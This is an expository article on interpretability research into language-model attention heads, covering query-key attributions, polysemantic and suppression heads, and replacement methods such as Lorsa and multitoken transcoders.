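The total score for "Sue" is 6.0. If the text also mentions an Aunt Sally, "Sally" scores only 2.9 because it lacks the feature in the first column. With no other competing tokens, "Sue" gets 96% of the attention. If a third token scores 8, the attention on "Sue" falls to 12%, although every number in the table stays the same.

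Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They can compute attributions, including negative ones, for every position, but they have to inspect these by hand to find out why the head didn't attend somewhere else.

The researchers tested the Aunt Sally explanation by turning down the feature for names of aunts and uncles at "Sally", only inside the query-key circuits of the relevant heads. The model then predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally". They had to change roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to get this effect, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of all the other heads. They attribute the difference to the kind of self-repair seen in GPT-2 small.

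### Line widths, split words and years

A QK attribution explains one score on one prompt. Such attributions can be correct on every prompt someone checks without giving a rule for other inputs. One head that Luger and colleagues studied shows how this can happen.

Earlier work had found that this head helps the model track line width. It attends from one newline to the previous one and, with help from character-counting heads in the layer below, computes the line's length. On a broad sample of text, the head also joined words that the tokeniser had split, attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". Its third use was for years such as 1776, which the tokeniser splits into "1" and "776". The head attends from "776" to "1".

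Luger and colleagues found that these three uses covered most of the examples they looked at. They also ran principal component analysis on the head's queries, keys and outputs to find the directions in which each set of vectors varied most. Each set separated into clusters that matched the three uses, so this head seems to be polysemantic, like head 1.4 in the four-layer model. Its uses start from different kinds of token, so they may rarely compete for the same attention.

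When Luger and colleagues tried each year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986. The attributions on individual years had paired a feature for the token "1" with a feature for the three digits after it, which suggests a rule that covers every year from 1000 to 1999. Neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had revealed the cutoff, and they don't explain it.

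### A head for more than multiple choice

Another head first appeared in work on multiple-choice questions, in which Kamath and colleagues asked the model when the Second World War ended and offered three dates. A "correct answer" feature was active at 1945, and certain heads attended to that date because this feature matched a query feature indicating that the model was about to answer. The query-side bias also matched the "correct answer" feature, so these heads tended to attend to correct answers even without a question.

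Luger and colleagues examined one such head on ordinary text and found no multiple-choice questions among its strongest examples. One example involved completing code that classifies sentiment, and another involved following a dialogue between two speakers. The output-value circuit always copied what was stored at the attended position. The query-key circuit matched features for content the model had marked as relevant with features for being about to produce such content.

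Different features were active in each setting, so the head might have had several unrelated uses. To check, Luger and colleagues multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key weights and looked for other features that pointed in a similar direction after the same multiplication. They found features for relevant content in other settings. These features were nearly at right angles to the "correct answer" feature in the residual stream, but the key weights mapped them to similar directions. For the line-width head, the same test on a year feature found only other year features.

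The researchers' best guess is that the answer-selection head has a single, general use. They aren't fully convinced, because they checked only a handful of examples and have no description of that use precise enough to test on new text. Their caution seems right, since a description as loose as "attend to what is relevant" could fit almost any useful head.

### The item that does not belong

The head that attended from "Ivory" to "a" is the clearest case of suppression in the study. Its strongest examples involved places, people and teams, but the tokens it linked weren't related in the obvious way. From "Madrid", the head attended to Messi rather than Modrić, who played for Real Madrid. From "Europe", it attended to Zambia in a list of otherwise European countries.

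Luger and colleagues then generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities and claimed they were all in one country, though one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four, compared with 20% expected by chance.

To see where the difference comes from, they computed the head's query vectors for countries and its key vectors for cities, and subtracted the average from each group. The table gives the mean cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and −1 for vectors in opposite directions:

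| Pair | Where measured | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Country and its own cities | residual stream | +0.17 |
| Country and its own cities | head's queries and keys | −0.47 |
| Country and cities elsewhere | head's queries and keys | +0.01 |

The model represents a country and its cities as related, and the head's query and key weights reverse the sign. The near-zero value for cities elsewhere is less informative than it looks, because subtracting the averages makes a country's dot products with all the cities sum to roughly zero. If the products with its own few cities are strongly negative, those with the many other cities have to be slightly positive. The figures therefore show that a country's own cities score lower than other cities, but not whether the head tends to attend to cities in general.

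This is suppression through a lower attention score. In the naming circuit, the S-inhibition heads lower the score of "John" by changing another head's queries, whereas here the head's own weights produce the low score. The foreign city doesn't need to act as a distractor either. Suppose all five cities would score 3 without this effect, and the exponentials of all other scores add up to 20. Each city then gets about 17% of the attention. If the effect lowers the four home cities' scores by 4 and leaves the foreign city's score unchanged, the foreign city's share rises to 48% and each home city's falls to 0.9%. The combined share of the non-city tokens also rises, from 17% to 48%, which wouldn't happen if the foreign city were just blocking the other cities.

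Luger and colleagues tested the Zambian text by replacing "Ivory Coast" with other places. The last column below converts each weight into the lead of "a" in attention score over all other positions combined, $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, where $a$ is the weight:

| Place the head attends from | Attention to "a" | Lead of "a" |
|---|---|---|
| Ivory Coast | 0.87 | +1.9 |
| Zambia | 0.08 | −2.4 |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 | −2.2 |
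| The other 51 African countries (median) | 0.27 | −1.0 |

The fall from 0.87 to 0.08 fits the explanation, since the features at "a" now belong to the same country as the query. But "Ivory Coast" is an extreme starting point, because a typical African country other than Zambia gives a weight of 0.27, which is much closer to Zambia's result on the scale of scores. Something about "Ivory Coast" other than its mismatch with Zambia must cause much of the original attention.

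### What the account leaves out

Even with this mechanism in mind, Luger and colleagues often could not explain the head's behaviour on ordinary text. Some examples had nothing to do with places, and others showed attention between places in the same region, with no odd one out. They think they have found only part of what the head does with places, and they do not think this part separates neatly from the rest. Their analysis covers where the head attends but not what it adds to the model's predictions, so it's unclear what the model gains from singling out the odd item.

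Competition between positions is a larger gap. Luger and colleagues looked at one pair of positions at a time, and they point out that they would have missed any logic that depends on competition among keys. A head could follow the rule "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" just by giving A a higher score than B. The absence rules in GPT-2 small work this way, and Luger and colleagues would like to know how often heads in larger models do the same.

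Kamath and colleagues found another case of score-based suppression in the same model. When they asked whether a banana is yellow, one set of heads, which they call concordance heads, attended from "yellow" to "banana". When they changed the colour to red, a different set, which they call discordance heads, attended from "red" to "banana". The pair "banana" and "yellow" raised the score in the concordance heads and lowered it in the discordance heads, and "banana" and "red" did the opposite.

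They also tested how these heads affect the model's answer. In the prompt about a yellow banana, they turned down a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one, but only in these heads' queries. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". This experiment links suppressed attention to the model's output, which the study of cities does not do. The same heads also seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

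### Two replacements for a layer of heads

Individual heads may be the wrong units to study if one head has several uses and several heads share one use. Two methods replace an attention layer with a larger number of simpler units and train them to reproduce the layer's output.

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, call theirs low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa. They applied it to Pythia-160M and to Llama 3.1 8B. Each unit reads a single direction from earlier positions and writes a single direction. Its activation at position $i$ is

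$$z_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,(w_V\cdot x_j)$$

where $w_V$ is the direction it reads. The unit then adds $z_i$ times its output direction to the layer's output. In Pythia, about 6,000 units replace 12 heads, and only the 64 with the largest activations can write at any position. In Llama, about 32,000 replace 32 heads and 128 can write.

Each group of 64 units in Pythia, or 128 in Llama, shares one set of query and key weights, which are as wide as those of an original head. When He and colleagues narrowed these weights, the replacement became much less accurate. Each group is therefore much like an ordinary head, except that it uses only some of its output directions at a time.

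The units can be very specific. For "36+62=" in Llama, three units together identify the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. In Pythia, He and colleagues also found units for induction, copy suppression and resting attention on the first token.

Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic built multitoken transcoders, which leave the original attention weights as they are. An encoder turns the vector at each earlier position into feature activations. Each feature $f$ then travels to later positions according to its own mixture of the original heads' attention weights,

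$$A^{f}=\sum_h c_{fh}\,A^{h}$$

and a decoder writes the result. The coefficients $c_{fh}$ are fixed for each feature and can be negative. An invented example with three heads shows how such a mixture can isolate a pattern that no single head follows:

| | Target token | Token P | Token Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Head 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Head 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Head 1 + head 2 − head 3 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

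Jermyn and colleagues trained 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. One feature attended to surprising items, such as a few 2s in a long list of 1s. This resembles Haiku's preference for the foreign city.

### Evidence that several heads share a pattern

In the toy models of superposition, researchers knew the true patterns and could see them spread over several heads. In a language model, they have to infer whether patterns are spread this way from how well the replacement units correspond to the original heads.

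For each Lorsa unit in Pythia, He and colleagues counted how many original heads are needed to account for more than 90% of its output. One head was enough for about half the units. A quarter needed two heads, an eighth needed three and the remaining eighth needed more. In an appendix, they conclude that about half the units are spread over several heads, but in the main text they put the figure at about 25%. The figures would agree if the main text counted only units that need three or more heads, though they don't say that it does.

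A shared output isn't necessarily superposition. For example, one unit that predicts "you" by induction draws almost equally on two original heads, but both are induction heads themselves. They may be redundant, and a researcher could find the pattern in either one.

Jermyn and colleagues compared their transcoders with a version that ties each feature to a single head. To reach the same error, the restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features, and its features more often attended between tokens that seemed unrelated. The team considered this moderate evidence for superposition. That seems about right, because any restriction can be expected to make the fit worse, and heads that duplicate each other imperfectly would also favour features that combine heads.

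They also found signs of sharing between layers. A sparse autoencoder trained on the value vectors of two layers together needed roughly half as many active features as two separate autoencoders to reach the same error. Lorsa and their transcoders, as trained, cannot capture this sharing because each replaces one layer at a time.

A year later, Luger and colleagues, whose team overlapped with Jermyn's, wrote that they suspected superposition but had "no confirmed example in a real LLM". They wanted stricter evidence, a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head but becomes clear when several are viewed together. They added that a head with several uses needn't be in superposition, because it writes in many directions and later components can separate its uses without another head. They haven't determined whether this is true of the line-width head.

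*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing a shared mechanism, but in a four-layer model with only 67 million parameters. It splits the weight matrices into simple parts that can cover all the heads in a layer. One query part in the second layer was active on nearly every token. Removing it sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head of the layer that had attended to them strongly, while removing other query parts made no visible difference. The heads appeared to read mostly different information from those tokens, so they weren't simply duplicates. But one of them was already recognisable as a previous-token head, so the example may not meet Luger's standard.

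### Why the attention goes where it does

The two replacements differ most in what they can explain about attention:

| | Lorsa | Multitoken transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the attention weights | new query and key weights, shared within groups | mixtures of the original heads' weights |
| Evidence of sharing between heads | a quarter to a half of the units in Pythia-160M | single-head version needs 2–4 times as many active features |
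| Explains why attention goes where it does | partly, for the replacement's own scores | no |

A multitoken transcoder can show which positions a feature connects and what it carries between them. But it takes the original attention weights as given, so it can't explain how the model computes them. For a multiple-choice question, it would show information moving from the right answer but not how the model picked that answer.

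Lorsa has its own queries and keys, so researchers can trace an attention score to the features that produced it. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* presents a later version for Qwen3-1.7B that lists the query and key features behind each unit's attention. These features explain the replacement's attention, but the original model may attend for different reasons. When He and colleagues fixed Lorsa's query and key weights at those of the original heads, it left 12.4% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained, compared with 11.3% when it learned them from scratch, so the learned weights must do something that the original ones don't. Units within a group also share attention weights, and He and colleagues found groups whose units had no clear connection in meaning.

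Jermyn and colleagues tried to explain the original attention weights directly by training pairs of query and key features whose combined scores, after a softmax, should reproduce a head's weights. In nearly every variant, almost all of the result came from about a thousand induction features. When each feature used only one direction for the query and one for the key, they couldn't match the original weights closely with a reasonable number of active features. A similar problem arose when He and colleagues narrowed Lorsa's queries and keys. Both results suggest that attention often depends on many directions at once, although Jermyn and colleagues say that their training setup could also be the cause. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for groups of directions instead, and identifies some in large language models that correspond to recognisable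 categories of meaning.

Researchers could include competition by using the weight parts that Bushnaq and colleagues found. Each attention score in their model is a sum over pairs of query and key parts, and the same pairs apply to every input. A researcher can leave out one pair, recompute the softmax and see which positions gain or lose attention. One pair raised the scores of punctuation and line breaks in nearly every head of the layer, but some heads still attended to these tokens only at short range. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that other pairs may outcompete this pair at longer distances.
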